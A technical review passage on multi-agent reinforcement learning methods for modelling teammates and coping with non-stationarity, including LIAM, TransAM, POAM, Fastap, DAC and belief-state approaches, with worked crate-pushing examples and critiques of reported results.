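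The gap between AIM and QMIX is much larger on three of the maps, but we can't attribute all of it to inferring actions, since AIM also adds memory of teammates' situations, attention and several training losses. Performance fell when the researchers removed any one of the action portrait, the belief portrait or the filter. Removing the action-prediction loss did less harm than removing either the loss that keeps beliefs steady or the one that makes an agent rate its own perception as most accurate. A steady impression of a teammate may therefore help more than an exact prediction of its next action.

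The number of teammates that pass the filter also affected the results. Including too few left out useful information, while including too many added distractions. AIM cannot adjust this number during a game. AIM also improved MAPPO and MADDPG when added to them, so its benefits are not limited to QMIX.

These results cover teams that finish learning before they lose access to one another's actions. If teammates keep learning after that, the portraits can't be retrained without the true actions, and their predictions will become increasingly out of date.

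## Modelling how teammates behave

A teammate model describes how a teammate tends to act, rather than what it did at one step as an inferred action does, so it stays useful for as long as the tendency lasts. The agent builds the model from its own history and feeds it to its policy, which becomes π(a_i | o_i, z), where z is the agent's current estimate of how its teammates behave. Researchers usually call this opponent modelling, even when the other agent is a teammate.

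This input serves the same purpose as the fingerprints that mark when experience in a replay buffer was collected. Unlike fingerprints, a teammate model uses evidence about the teammate rather than the stage of training, so it can also work with a partner whose training history is unknown.

### Choosing between known types

The simplest model of a teammate is a list of possible types. Suppose a robot at the crate knows that its partner is either unreliable (p = 0.2) or reliable (p = 0.8), with equal probability, and that the penalties are too noisy to reveal what the partner did. A push then moves the crate with probability 0.18 or 0.72. Each successful push multiplies the odds that the partner is reliable by 0.72 / 0.18 = 4, and each failed push multiplies them by 0.28 / 0.82, or about 0.34. After two successes in two pushes, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

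If w is the probability that the partner is reliable, the robot should expect the partner to push with probability 0.2 + 0.6w. Pushing is worthwhile for the robot when this probability is above 1/3, so w must be above about 0.22.

| Results so far | Odds of the reliable type | w | Expected push probability | Better action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Push |
| Moved twice | 16 | 0.94 | 0.76 | Push |
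| Failed once | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Push |
| Failed twice | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.26 | Wait |

A robot that always chooses the action with the higher immediate reward stops pushing after two initial failures, so it never learns whether its partner is reliable. With a reliable partner, this happens 8% of the time. One more push would reduce the robot's reward by an average of 0.06, but with 100 trials left, knowing the partner's type would increase its total reward by about 4.4. The robot should therefore keep testing for a while.

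### How the estimate lags behind a learning partner

The calculation assumes that the partner's type never changes. If the partner is unreliable for the first 20 pushes and the crate moves about as often as expected, the odds become roughly 300,000 to 1 against the reliable type. If the partner then learns to push with probability 0.8, the robot needs about 18 more pushes to get back to even odds. After 200 pushes with the unreliable partner, it would need about 180. By then the robot chooses to wait, so it collects this evidence only when it explores.

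A partner that learns gradually causes a further problem because it spends time at values of p that match neither type. At p = 0.5, successes and failures almost cancel out, so the odds hardly move. Pushing is already better than waiting by 0.15 at that point, but a robot that has concluded that its partner won't help could keep waiting for a very long time.

One remedy is to allow for the partner changing type. If the robot assumes a 1% chance that the partner switches type before each trial, w can never fall below 0.01 at the start of a trial. Three successful pushes in a row then raise it from 0.01 to 0.46, which is enough to justify pushing. The drawback is that the robot can never be quite certain of a partner's type, even when that type is fixed.

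### Learning the model from teammates' data

In most tasks nobody can list the types, so a neural network has to learn what distinguishes one teammate from another. An early example is DPIQN, which Hong, Su and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*. The network has two branches. One predicts the other agent's action, and in doing so produces a vector of "policy features". The network multiplies these features into the second branch, which estimates the agent's own action values. The total loss is

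L = λ · L_Q + L_PI, with λ = 1 / √L_PI

L_Q is the usual Q-learning error and L_PI is the cross-entropy of the predicted action. If the network guesses uniformly among five actions, L_PI is 1.61 and λ is 0.79. When L_PI falls to 0.04, λ rises to 5. Training therefore focuses first on predicting the other agent and later on learning the action values, and the focus should shift back if the other agent changes and becomes harder to predict. Without λ, the action values became too high and performance suffered.

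Hong and colleagues tested DPIQN on football games with one learning agent and up to three others. It outperformed ordinary deep Q-networks, including when collaborators or opponents changed their policies. They designed a version with recurrent memory for strategies that an agent can't infer from a few images.

LIAM, short for Local Information Agent Modelling, is designed for agents that see only part of the environment. It comes from Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's own observations and actions into a vector z_t at each step. A decoder then tries to reconstruct from z_t what the other agents observed and did at that step. Over an episode of H steps, the loss is

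L = (1/H) · Σ_t [ ‖ f_o(z_t) − o_-i,t ‖² − log f_π(a_-i,t | z_t) ]

where f_o is the decoder's reconstruction of the others' observations and f_π is the probability it gives to their true actions. Training needs the other agents' data for these targets. Afterwards the agent discards the decoder and keeps the encoder, which runs on local data alone.

One test task shows what z_t can capture. Two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour and must communicate it in a message with no pre-agreed meaning. In one episode, the LIAM agent was red but at first headed for the blue landmark. It sent several different messages, observed how its partner reacted, and corrected its course after about ten steps. From that point in an episode, the decoder typically identified both the partner's action and the agent's own colour more than 90% of the time.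 Leaving the agent's own actions out of the encoder lowered LIAM's returns significantly, because the partner's reactions cannot be interpreted without the messages that caused them.

Papoudakis and colleagues also used a foraging game and a chase in which the agent was the prey. In all three tasks, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a model that received the others' real observations and actions throughout than to those of a recurrent network with no teammate model. A classifier trained to identify the partner's policy did nearly as well as LIAM in the coloured-landmark task, where the policies were clearly distinct, but it couldn't distinguish the policies in the other two tasks. In the landmark task, the variant of LIAM that reconstructed only the agent's own data performed worst. This is a reason for caution about methods such as Fang and colleagues', which learn from the agent's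 own next observation and reward.

In every task, however, the other agents used one of ten fixed policies prepared in advance, drawn at random for each episode and kept until it ended. The results therefore show that an agent can adapt to an unknown partner from a set it has trained with. Papoudakis and colleagues leave to future work whether learning stays stable when every agent is learning. In that case, the decoder's targets would keep shifting, the meaning of z would shift with them, and the agent's policy would have to adapt to both changes.

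### Does a more accurate model earn more reward?

*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) replaces LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer, which can directly compare all the steps in a stretch of history. For each step, the transformer receives the agent's previous reward, previous action and current observation as separate inputs. The loss has the same two parts as LIAM's, and the partners are again fixed and trained in advance.

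The TransAM experiments used four tasks: a chase, a navigation task in which three agents cover three landmarks, the foraging game, and Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. TransAM matched or exceeded every other method, including a baseline that received the other agents' observations and actions, though LIAM performed similarly. In the foraging game, TransAM modelled its partner poorly and barely improved on other methods.

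The next table compares TransAM with three altered versions in the navigation task.

| Version | Return | Partners' actions predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TransAM | −48.76 | 85.7 |
| One combined input per step | −48.94 | 78.7 |
| Average over the whole history | −49.37 | 61.7 |
| Predicts only actions | −49.93 | 72.1 |

Averaging over the history lowered prediction accuracy by 24 percentage points but the return by only about 1%, and the version with the worst return was not the one with the worst accuracy. Another method in the comparison predicted actions as well as TransAM or better in three of the four tasks, yet had the lowest returns in most of them. A developer should choose a teammate model by the team's return, because high prediction accuracy may only mean that the model has learned details the policy can't use.

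### Several learners among unfamiliar partners

LIAM and TransAM each control one agent. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) considers teams in which the number of controlled agents varies. Its example is a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots, and any mix of robots from two companies may be present.

Training one adaptable agent and copying it is not enough, as a small game shows. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Agents the developer doesn't control choose 1 with probability 1/3. If the developer controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that agent does, so training can't teach it anything. If the developer controls two agents and gives them the same policy, the team still wins at most 4/9 of the time. But if one of them always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team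 wins whenever the third agent chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

POAM trains the controlled agents together. Each has an encoder and decoder, trained with a loss like LIAM's that covers all its teammates, and both its policy and its value function receive the encoder's output. The agents learn with independent PPO and share one set of network parameters. The value function also learns from the uncontrolled agents' experience, which helped considerably. The policy does not, because PPO's policy update is sensitive to data from other policies.

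The uncontrolled partners came from five teams, each trained with a different algorithm. POAM reached the highest final return in a chase task and in two of four StarCraft battles. In the other two battles, with eight and ten allies, the same method without a teammate model eventually caught up. Wang and colleagues find this unsurprising because the encoder adds no information that the agent's own history lacks, and mainly makes learning faster.

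Both versions did worse with partners they had not trained with, but the teammate model still helped, significantly so in the three tasks where POAM had led. The modelled teammates included the other controlled agents, which were also learning. This brings POAM closer than LIAM to the problem of concurrent learning, but the uncontrolled partners were fixed and the learners shared their parameters.

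### Partners that switch policy within an episode

A partner may also change in the middle of an episode, for example when a different robot takes over. *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for this case called Fastap. It first generates many groups of teammates and clusters them by behaviour, so that the agent doesn't waste effort on distinctions that don't matter.

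The sorting starts from the Chinese restaurant process. The k-th group joins an existing cluster of n groups with prior probability n / (k − 1 + α), or starts a new cluster with probability α / (k − 1 + α). If there are clusters of five and three groups and α = 1, the ninth group joins them with prior probabilities 5/9 and 3/9, and starts a new cluster with probability 1/9. Fastap combines these priors with how well each cluster's profile predicts the new group's actions.

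The agents then learn a context, which here is a vector that stands for the current teammates. During training, an encoder with access to the whole state and all actions produces z_t, and its loss includes

Σ_m E‖ z_t,m − z̄_m ‖² − log det R

The first term pulls the context for cluster m towards that cluster's running average z̄_m at every step, including the earliest ones, which encourages the agent to recognise its teammates quickly. The second term uses the matrix R to compare the cluster averages and rewards keeping them apart. Each agent also learns a local encoder that uses the agent's own history to imitate the central encoder, and it reconstructs its teammates' observations and actions as LIAM does.

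The table gives average returns in the foraging game. ESCP is a single-agent method for environments that change suddenly.

| Steps between switches | Fastap | Fastap without clusters | LIAM | ESCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switches | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.618 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.562 | 0.400 | 0.415 | 0.404 |
| 2 to 9 | 0.484 | 0.222 | 0.401 | 0.514 |
| Always 3 | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.362 | 0.271 |

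When teammates switched every five to eight steps, Fastap's return fell by 12% and LIAM's by 30%. LIAM's context also lagged behind the switches, much as the robot's odds do at the crate. Without its clusters, Fastap did no better than LIAM. ODITS, which adapts to new teammates between episodes, nearly equalled Fastap when there were no switches, but its score fell from 0.637 to 0.352 with them. The last two rows are much less certain, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.31.

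In their description of the method, Zhang and colleagues say that partners switch policies only during evaluation, but elsewhere they call the five-to-eight-step schedule the training distribution. Either way, the partners switch between policies that have finished training, but a partner that is still learning passes through policies that may not belong to any cluster.

### Predicting how a partner will learn

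A learning partner's changes are not arbitrary, so an agent could try to predict them. Davies, Tian and Wang proposed this in 2020 as LeMOL (Learning to Model Opponent Learning). Their model tracks how another agent's behaviour develops during training, and they found it more accurate and stable than a model that simply imitates that agent's actions.

In the crate example, noise makes it hard to model how the partner learns. Suppose the partner's probability of pushing rises by 0.01 per trial, and the robot could see each of its partner's actions. The partner's average push rate over the last 20 trials would underestimate its probability of pushing on the next trial by about 0.105. When that probability reaches 0.40, the robot would estimate 0.295 and wait, although pushing would already be the better choice. Fitting a straight line to the same 20 trials and extending it removes the lag but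 roughly doubles the typical random error, from about 0.10 to 0.21, so the simple average still predicts better here. A model of the partner's learning needs either a longer record or good prior knowledge of how such partners learn.

An agent can also learn to adapt within an episode, without an explicit model of its partner's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent has its own reward. Each round, the agents earn 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

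Each agent is a recurrent network that receives the whole history of a 100-round game, including its partner's moves. It plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple partner with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent must work out which kind of partner it has from the partner's moves. This inference happens in context, because the network's weights stay fixed during the game.

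Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, over ten seeds and with two learning algorithms. They ended up defecting when they trained without the simple partners or were given a label that identified the partner. The label removed the need to infer anything, so the agents never learned to adapt during a game.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion. An agent that adapts within a game can be extorted, meaning its partner can manipulate it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In a separate experiment that started with two extortionate agents, those trained with A2C (a standard actor-critic method) first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection.

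This explanation does not apply to a team with a shared reward, because its members gain nothing from extorting one another. The training method might still be useful for such a team. A crate robot that trained with many unlabelled partners, some fixed and some learning, would have a reason to use its first pushes to find out which kind of partner it has. Nobody has shown here that this training stabilises a cooperative team whose members can't see one another's actions.

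### Learning cautiously from an erratic partner

An agent can react less strongly when its partner is hard to predict, instead of trying to predict the partner's changes. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. With one set of payoffs in the paper, a hunter earns 5 if both choose stag, −5 if it is the only one to choose stag, and 2 if it chooses hare. Stag is then the better choice if the partner chooses it with probability above 0.70.

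Ordinary caution makes cooperation harder. If a hunter subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation of its reward from the value of stag, the threshold rises from 0.70 to about 0.74, because stag is the only risky choice. Ganguly and colleagues therefore leave the rewards alone and shrink the policy update. The agent observes its partner's moves and keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often it chooses stag. Whenever the agent itself has chosen stag, it multiplies the advantage by a trust factor

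τ = 1 / ( 1 + β · p̂ · (1 − p̂) )

With β = 1, τ is 0.8 for the least predictable partner (p̂ = 0.5) and close to 1 for a very predictable one.

According to their theorem, this lowers the threshold for cooperation. For the payoffs above, the formula gives a drop from 0.70 to 0.68, but their table lists 0.58. The effect also depends on the baseline, the average reward that the agent subtracts to compute an advantage. If the baseline is the average under the agent's current policy, the trust factor changes how fast the policy moves but not its direction, and the threshold stays at 0.70. Their algorithm instead uses an average of past rewards. The threshold falls to about 0.65 if that average is 4 because cooperation used to work, and rises to 0.72 if it is 1 after a run of failures.

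In the main experiment, agents with β = 1 settled on stag, while ordinary PPO chose it about 63% of the time. But the partner was a random process that picked a new strategy at every step, and it would choose stag only half the time. With the payoffs above, always choosing stag against such a partner earns an average of 0 per round, while hare earns 2, so steady cooperation would be a mistake.

The appendix results add to the doubts because they reverse the main experiment's finding. When the partner was very noisy, agents with β = 1 cooperated only about half the time by the end, while those with β = −1 stayed above 90%. Ganguly and colleagues also call β = 1 "risk-seeking" in one place and "risk-averse" in the other. The trust factor takes very little computation, so a developer can easily try it, but these results are not a good reason to rely on it.

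### Teammate models for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a teammate model more to predict than actions alone. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to predict its partner's reasoning. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want.

During training, the partner is a copy of the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers take the network's internal state at ten points in the partner's written reasoning: the first and last tokens, and the middle token of each of eight stretches in between. The agent sees only its own context, and learns to produce ten vectors ẑ_k that match these states z_k. The loss is

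L = 1 − (1/10) · Σ_k cos( ẑ_k, z_k )

where cos is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Training uses no task reward. When it acts, the agent first generates its ten vectors and then continues its own reasoning with them as context.

In three Overcooked kitchens, with 30 seeds each, the vectors raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent that received its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the vectors achieved about half of that possible gain. An agent trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words scored only 97.6. Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that a written description commits the agent to one guess, while a vector can represent several possibilities at once.

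The agent also did better with partners it had never trained with, by 17.3 points on average with GPT-5.4 and about 8 with Gemma-4. These partners did not learn during the tests, so the method addresses the same problem as LIAM, which is how to work with an unfamiliar partner that is not learning. It also has a similar requirement, because training needs access to the partner's reasoning.

### Agents that model each other

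If a partner also models the agent, a complete model of the partner would have to include the partner's model of the agent, which includes a model of the partner, and so on without end. Wallace and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Reasoning further ahead about a teammate doesn't necessarily help. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway that only one can pass at a time. A robot that expects its partner to go will wait. If both reason this way, both wait, and if both think one step further and expect the other to wait, both go. They coordinate only if one reasons a step further than the other. Adaptive ToM, one of Sivakumaran and colleagues' comparison methods, therefore estimates how many steps ahead the partner is reasoning. It scored 98.9 in the Overcooked kitchens, 4.2 points more than the untrained model.

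The regress matters less if the partner has stopped learning. However complicated the partner's reasoning about the agent, its next action depends on its history through a fixed rule, so a model with memory can learn to predict the action without representing the reasoning. The model needs the agent's own actions as input because the partner reacts to them. Sivakumaran and colleagues' agent still learned some second-order knowledge. When asked what its partner believed the agent was trying to do, it chose the right answer from six options 52.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% before training.

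This reply fails when both agents keep learning. Some methods calculate how an agent's behaviour will affect its partner's next update. Weis and colleagues note that these methods assume a particular learning rule for the partner and become inconsistent if the partner uses such a method too. Their agents avoid this nested calculation by learning from experience with a mixed pool of partners.

At the crate, two robots that model each other can also hold mistaken beliefs that become self-fulfilling. Suppose each uses the two-type calculation but starts with only a 20% belief that its partner is reliable. That is below the 22% needed to justify pushing, so both wait. Each correctly predicts that its partner won't push and never sees evidence against its belief, although both would push if they expected the other to. A few scheduled test pushes would get both robots pushing, provided they make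 them on the same trials.

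## Representing the whole team's influence in one learned variable

Separate models of each teammate contain more information than an agent needs. Teammates affect the agent's next state and reward only through its induced dynamics, so it can learn a single variable that describes those dynamics without recording which teammate did what.

In the earlier three-robot example, the crate moves with probability 0.9 if A pushes and at least one of its partners, B and C, helps. If B pushes with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, at least one of them helps 84% of the time, and their pushes reduce the team's reward by 0.3 per trial on average. If B and C swap probabilities, both figures stay the same. Separate models of B and C would have to be updated after the swap, but a variable that describes A's induced dynamics would not change.

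*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global State Prediction* (Bloom, Paliwal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to robots that grip one object and carry it past obstacles. A network predicts how far the whole group will turn, and each robot's policy receives this number as an extra input. These robots did better than both robots that exchanged no messages and robots that broadcast their positions and velocities. However, each robot must still share its average proximity reading, and all of them learn one policy from a common replay buffer.

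The variable describes the team's effect on a single agent, so its size need not grow with the team, although the number of possible effects may. With ten partners, two values are enough if it only matters whether at least one pushes. If the crate's path depends on exactly who pushes, there may be 1,024 cases, one for each joint action, and a variable with fewer values has to merge some of them.

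The drawback of a single variable is that it does not distinguish one teammate from another. Suppose C breaks down. A should then push if B's probability is 0.8 and wait if it is 0.2. With separate teammate models, A could choose correctly at once. The single variable had the same value in both cases before the breakdown, so A would have to learn from new experience which action is right.

### A family of decision processes

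Li and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Context (DAC) method learns such a variable without any information from teammates. It treats the agent's task as a contextual Markov decision process, a family of ordinary Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different dynamics. A context c determines which member of the family applies, and therefore the transition probabilities P_c(s′ | s, a_i) and rewards r_c(s, a_i).

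Each joint policy of the teammates corresponds to a context. In the original two-robot crate task, a push works 18% of the time in the context where p = 0.2 and 72% of the time in the one where p = 0.8. The dynamics are fixed within each context, so non-stationarity consists of switches between contexts that the agent cannot observe but may be able to infer.

To infer the context, the agent keeps its latest k transitions in a sliding window. An encoder network assigns the window to one of m discrete contexts. A decoder network then receives that context together with the state and the agent's own action at each step in the window, and predicts the next state and the reward. The two networks learn together by minimising

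L = − Σ_h log p(s_{h+1}, r_h | s_h, a_{i,h}, c_t), with h running over the k steps in the window

The decoder already has the state and the agent's action, so the context can reduce the loss only by adding information about whatever else affected the outcome. A discrete choice would normally block the gradients that training needs, so the encoder uses Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to choosing one option.

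The agent also learns a value for each combination of state, action and context. It moves Q_i(s, a_i, c) towards the target

r + γ · max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′, c′)

where c′ is the context of the window that ends one step later. The context works like a fingerprint in the replay buffer, except that the agent infers it from what happened instead of reading it off the training clock. Transitions from a partner with p = 0.2 therefore need not distort the values for p = 0.8.

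In multi-step tasks, the values can still drift, as a central critic's do, because the target depends on the next context, which depends on the teammates' current policies.

### Choosing an action before the context is known

An agent cannot look up the current context when it chooses an action, because the window must include the transition which that action will produce. Li and colleagues therefore give each action its highest value over all contexts:

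φ_i(s, a_i) = max_c Q_i(s, a_i, c)

This is called the optimistic marginal value. It is the value an action would have if the teammates responded in the best way, so using it also addresses relative overgeneralisation. With discrete contexts, the agent can find the maximum by comparing m numbers.

Early in training, the agent has seen few combinations of actions and contexts, so these values are unreliable. The agent therefore acts on a second value function, Q_S(s, a_i), which has no context input. This function learns by ordinary Q-learning, with an additional loss that pulls it towards φ_i:

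L_S + β · KL( π_S ‖ π_φ )

L_S is the usual Q-learning error. The policy π_S chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value under Q_S, and π_φ does the same using φ_i. As Q_S improves, the agents collect more informative experience, which improves the context-based values that guide Q_S.

### What the contexts stand for

Li and colleagues first tested DAC on the three-action game from the I2Q experiments, in which the reward is 8 for matching on the first action and 6 for matching on either of the others. They allowed four contexts. The table shows one agent's learned values.

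| Agent's action | Context 0 | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Highest attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | never occurs | −11 | 8.03 | never occurs | 8.03 |
| Second | 0.01 | −12 | 5.96 | 0.00 | 5.96 |
| Third | 0.06 | −12 | 5.95 | 0.00 | 5.95 |

The last column is very close to the true maxima of 8, 6 and 6. DAC, hysteretic Q-learning and I2Q found the best joint action, while independent Q-learning reached a reward of only 6.

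The contexts seem to have sorted trials by how well they turned out, although Li and colleagues conclude that they represent the partner's policy. If the partner plays the first action, the agent's three actions earn 8, −12 and −12, and no context in the table shows that pattern. Context 2 combines rewards of 8, 6 and 6, which require three different actions from the partner.

When outcomes are random, DAC would average over them before taking the maximum if each context stood for a teammate policy, as best possible Q-learning does. If the contexts stand for outcomes instead, the maximum selects lucky results, as in distributed Q-learning. At the heavy crate, which moves on only half of joint pushes, an encoder with a window of one trial could put successes and failures in different contexts. Pushing would then appear to be worth 0.4 instead of −0.1.

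A longer window reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In 13% of windows with 20 joint pushes, the crate moves at least 13 times. If the encoder gave those windows their own context, pushing would appear to be worth about 0.08, which is still better than waiting. The three-action game has fixed rewards, so it cannot show whether DAC makes this mistake. A developer could check by freezing the teammates and turning off their exploration. If the encoder still gives similar situations different contexts depending on luck, the contexts are tracking outcomes.

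The same game shows that a suitable weight β depends on the size of the rewards and on how much the agents explore. While both agents explore at random, Q-learning pulls Q_S towards the actions' average rewards of −5.33, −2 and −2. With β = 0.01, the extra loss would raise the first action's value by only about 0.001. Even with β = 1, that value would remain about 3.1 below the others. The extra loss has more influence once the agents rarely try the first action, because Q-learning then corrects that action's value less often.

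### DAC in larger tasks

In the predator–prey task, two predators earn 1 for capturing the prey together, and the team loses P if only one of them attacks. If a predator's partner attacks with probability q, attacking has a higher expected reward over a single step than holding back when q is above P / (1 + 2P). The second column gives this threshold.

| Penalty P | Break-even q | Independent Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | I2Q | DAC |
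|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | Fails | High return | Poor | High return |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Fails | High return | Poor | High return |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | Fails | High return |

Hysteretic learners ended with somewhat lower returns than they could have reached, which Li and colleagues attribute to overestimated values.

Li and colleagues also compared the four methods on four StarCraft maps, reporting the median of five seeds. DAC won more often than independent Q-learning on 5m_vs_6m, 3s_vs_4z and 3s_vs_5z, and about equally often on 2s_vs_1sc. Hysteretic Q-learning and I2Q did poorly on all four. Li and colleagues suggest that I2Q cannot construct its ideal transitions when agents see only part of the battlefield. This fits I2Q's proof, which requires every agent to observe the whole state, but it does not obviously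 explain the predator–prey results. I2Q also depends on a weight that balances valuable next states against realistic ones, so poor tuning may have contributed to its results.

This comparison omits Best possible Q-learning, the closest competing method to DAC. Like DAC, it takes a maximum over the teammates' possible behaviour, and it was available two years earlier. The comparison also omits independent PPO, which does well in StarCraft.

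The ablations varied the number of contexts, the window length and β. Too many contexts slowed learning, because each one received less data. Short windows made the inferred context fluctuate, and long ones were slow to reflect a change. Of the four lengths tested on 5m_vs_6m, from 10 to 30 transitions, 20 worked well. A β of 0.01 worked well across the harder maps. None of the ablations removed the contexts while keeping the rest of the system, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from representing the team.

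On 5m_vs_6m, an agent has four teammates, and each can stop, move in one of four directions or attack one of six enemies. That makes 11⁴, or 14,641, possible joint actions, but the tests used only 5 to 30 contexts. DAC can work only if most of those joint actions have similar effects on the agent.

Li and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The agents must experience a wide range of situations before the context-based values become accurate, which is hard to achieve in complex tasks. Computing the maximum also requires more computation as the number of contexts grows, so they propose searching a sample of contexts instead.

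Two related methods also learn contexts fully decentrally. *In-Context Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* starts from the same family of decision processes but bases its contexts on returns. In ADAPT (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each agent describes its surroundings object by object and conditions its policy on a context inferred from the observed dynamics, so it can handle a changing number of objects without retraining. Zhang and colleagues report that ADAPT transferred to new settings better than centrally trained methods did.

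### Learning the dynamics from one agent's experience

An agent can also leave the team's influence inside a model of the environment, without giving it a variable of its own. Niedziółka-Domański (2026), in *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, has each agent train a network to predict the next state and reward for each of its own actions. The agent also learns V(s), the value of being in a state under its current policy. To act, it looks one step ahead and usually picks the action with the highest

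r̂(s, a_i) + γ · V(ŝ′)

where r̂ and ŝ′ are the predicted reward and next state. The agent learns the model from its replay buffer but updates V only with its newest transition, because V describes the current policy. Training needs nothing from the teammates.

This design is meant to make the policy steadier, because a teammate's change does not affect the agent's choices until the model has learned it. But this only delays the agent's adjustment and does not remove the cause of the non-stationarity. A model trained on the crate's mixed buffer, half from p = 0.2 and half from p = 0.8, would underestimate the advantage of pushing just as ordinary Q-learning does. The model also predicts only one next state, so if a teammate is equally likely to go left or right, the best prediction under squared error is that it stays in the middle, which never happens.

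Niedziółka-Domański tested the method in cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding.

| Agents | Training episodes | Independent deep Q-learning | Model-based agents against MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200,000 | No improvement | Better |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | Did not solve the task | Comparable |
| 8 | 300,000 | Not tested | Comparable |

Matching a centrally trained method without sharing data is promising, but the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training seeds. The failure of independent Q-learning is also weak evidence that non-stationarity was the obstacle. In Fang and colleagues' five-agent version of the task, independent PPO did about as well as MAPPO, even though its agents were also learning at the same time. The model-based agents also differed from the Q-learners in that they didn't use old transitions to learn values.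 A fairer control would learn V in the same way but choose actions without the model.

Niedziółka-Domański acknowledges that measures of stability, such as how fast the policies change, are still needed to support the explanation. A preliminary version with memory improved during training in a pursuit task where agents see only their surroundings, but the experiment had no baseline.

### Learning to infer the state before training starts

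*Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) adds a learned estimate of the hidden state to I2Q. The resulting method, Belief-I2Q, has two stages.

In the first stage, the agents act at random for a short time while the environment reveals its true state. Each agent uses these data to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate likely states s from the agent's history h_i and a random vector z_i. It maximises

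E[ log p(s | h_i, z_i) ] − KL( q(z_i | s, h_i) ‖ p(z_i) )

The first term rewards reconstructing the state accurately. The second keeps z_i close to a fixed distribution, so the agent can later draw z_i at random without knowing s.

In the second stage, each agent draws several values of z_i, generates a state estimate from each, and averages the estimates into a belief about the state that includes uncertainty. The agents then train with a version of I2Q that adds this belief to each agent's observation. They no longer need the true state or one another's data.

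Pritz and Leung compared Belief-I2Q with recurrent versions of I2Q and hysteretic Q-learning in four grid tasks, with three seeds each. Belief-I2Q reached the best final performance in three of them. In one of these, the agents could visit an "oracle" that briefly revealed which of three corners held the treasure. The belief was vague and centred roughly between the corners before the visit, but clearly distinguished the three cases afterwards.

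The method did poorly in the fourth task, in which two of the ten agents knew where the larger rewards were and the others had to follow those two. The belief model had learned only from random movement, which gave no evidence that a teammate's direction could be a clue.

A belief trained in advance can become inaccurate as teammates learn, because the probability of a hidden state, given an agent's history, can depend on how its teammates behave. Suppose a robot can't see whether its partner has reached the crate. If the partner was there half the time during random play, the belief will stay near 50% even after the partner has learned to go there every time. In the three successful tasks, the agents mainly had to infer facts such as the treasure's location or the layout of the map, which don't depend on the teammates' policies. Belief-I2Q relies on I2Q's optimism to deal with changes in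 those policies. Retraining the belief model would require the true state again.

### One summary trained on all agents' observations

Agents that can share data during training can learn more directly what to infer about the team. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou et al., 2025) does this with a method called SMPE. Each agent encodes its current observation into a vector z_i, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct all the teammates' observations from that one vector. The policy receives z_i along with the agent's own history.

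Reconstructing everything would waste capacity on details that the agent cannot infer or does not need. SMPE therefore learns a filter w_i, which gives each feature of the teammates' observations a weight between 0 and 1. The reconstruction loss is

‖ w̃_i · o_-i − w_i · ô_-i ‖²

where o_-i contains the teammates' real observations, ô_-i is the reconstruction, and w̃_i is a delayed copy of the filter. Setting every weight to zero would make this loss vanish, so a second loss rewards larger weights. A separate critic learns to predict returns from the filtered observations, which encourages the filter to keep information that affects the team's reward.

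The size of z_i need not depend on the number of teammates, but the decoder's target grows in proportion to that number. The larger target is a burden only during training, because afterwards each agent needs only its own encoder and policy.

All of SMPE's agents learn together, so it also addresses a question that the LIAM experiments left open because their partners were fixed. Kontogiannis and colleagues update the encoder and decoder only at fixed intervals to keep the meaning of z_i from shifting too quickly.

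The experiments used six seeds per task. In a landmark-covering task with three, four, five and eight agents, SMPE outperformed MAPPO and three other methods. In foraging and warehouse tasks with rare rewards, each agent also received an exploration bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it had had a similar z_i. With this bonus, SMPE solved two foraging tasks that earlier work had listed as open challenges.

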